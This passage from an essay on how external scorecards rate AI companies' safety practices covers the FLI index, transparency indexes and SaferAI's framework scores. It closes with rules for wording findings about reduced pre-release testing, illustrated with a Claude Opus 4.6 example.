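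Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In risk assessment, the area that covers testing, the top three all got a C+. The overall ranking therefore helps little in deciding which of the three tests its models best. None of the 37 indicators covers launch timing.

Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) reports that only three of seven companies, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, answered in July 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports five responses for the next edition. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, when xAI stopped taking part. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the responses show that companies care, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even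 as capabilities grow* (2026), but they may show only that some companies care about their grade.

The survey produced useful information. OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which outsiders could not have worked out from release dates.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) listed ways for companies to raise their scores with "relatively modest effort", and suggested that Anthropic publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had done so by 2026. This is an improvement, but publishing a policy is easier than following it. The 2026 reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

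Transparency scores also rose when companies got involved. The average in Wan and colleagues' index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when companies began submitting their own reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 points. In 2025 the average fell to about 41. Part of the drop may be because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and made the test harder, but some companies had also stopped disclosing certain information. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

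Stelling and colleagues, of the French non-profit SaferAI, avoid the problem of selective answers by scoring only the safety frameworks. They give less credit to commitments that say "may" than to those that say "will". They acknowledge that a company could still score well by making promises it doesn't keep. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third of twelve. G42's framework may well be good, but a company that takes a rater's advice has an obvious advantage on that rater's test.

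xAI gave the clearest example of a yardstick disappearing. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework came out in August without them. Stelling and colleagues could lower xAI's scores for its weaker commitments because they had kept the earlier version and applied the same criteria to both. xAI may have had a technical reason for the change, but it published none.

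In response to these ratings, OpenAI said that it tests its models "rigorously", and Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models advance (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*). xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Anthropic and Meta did not respond. Mistral made the most specific objection, telling Axios that the 2026 index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, even though customers can then add their own safeguards. That could justify a different standard for safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

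The institute's reviewers may also be stricter than others. Axios notes that several of them are known for their concern about advanced AI, and the institute itself campaigns on the issue. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The main weakness of all outside scorecards is that the graders can't see what happens inside the companies, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out. A rating is therefore useful for tracking a company's published commitments over several years, but it is poor evidence about any single release.

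### Rules for reporting a finding

The wording should go no further than the evidence:

| What the observer has | What the observer can write |
|---|---|
| Dated documents that show a broken promise or a missed legal deadline | "Google took about five months to say whether governments had tested the model, which it had promised to disclose." |
| Dated documents that show less work than before | "Anthropic gave AISI half as many days as for the previous model." |
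| Several signals, but no view of internal testing | "Anthropic may have reduced its testing", with the estimated range |
| A launch close to a rival's | "The two models came out on the same day", without "because" |
| A company's own statement that competition was a reason | "Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause." |

An observer should not call either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Opus 4.6 "race-driven", because the public evidence doesn't show that competition caused either shortfall.

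The observer should send the finding to the developer before publishing it, allow a fixed time for a reply, and print the reply. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 of the 100 points, and the final scores were almost ten points higher. The observer should revise the finding if the developer replies with a dated document, but print a claim that nobody can check as a claim.

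Each finding also needs the date its evidence ends. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The evidence for the institute's 2026 grades ends on 3 June, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

Finally, the observer should state what would change the finding. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any company that calls its system safe to explain what would show that it isn't, and critics should accept the same rule. A finding on Opus 4.6 could read:

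As of 5 December 2026, public documents show that Anthropic gave the UK AISI three business days with Claude Opus 4.6, half as many as with Opus 4.5. They do not show whether Anthropic's testing as a whole shrank. The estimated chance that it did is between 15% and 65%, based on assumed likelihood ratios. OpenAI launched a model on the same day, but no public evidence shows that this affected Anthropic's testing. Records of the staff hours spent testing both models would change the estimate. A launch plan made before Anthropic knew OpenAI's date would be evidence against competition as the reason for the timing.
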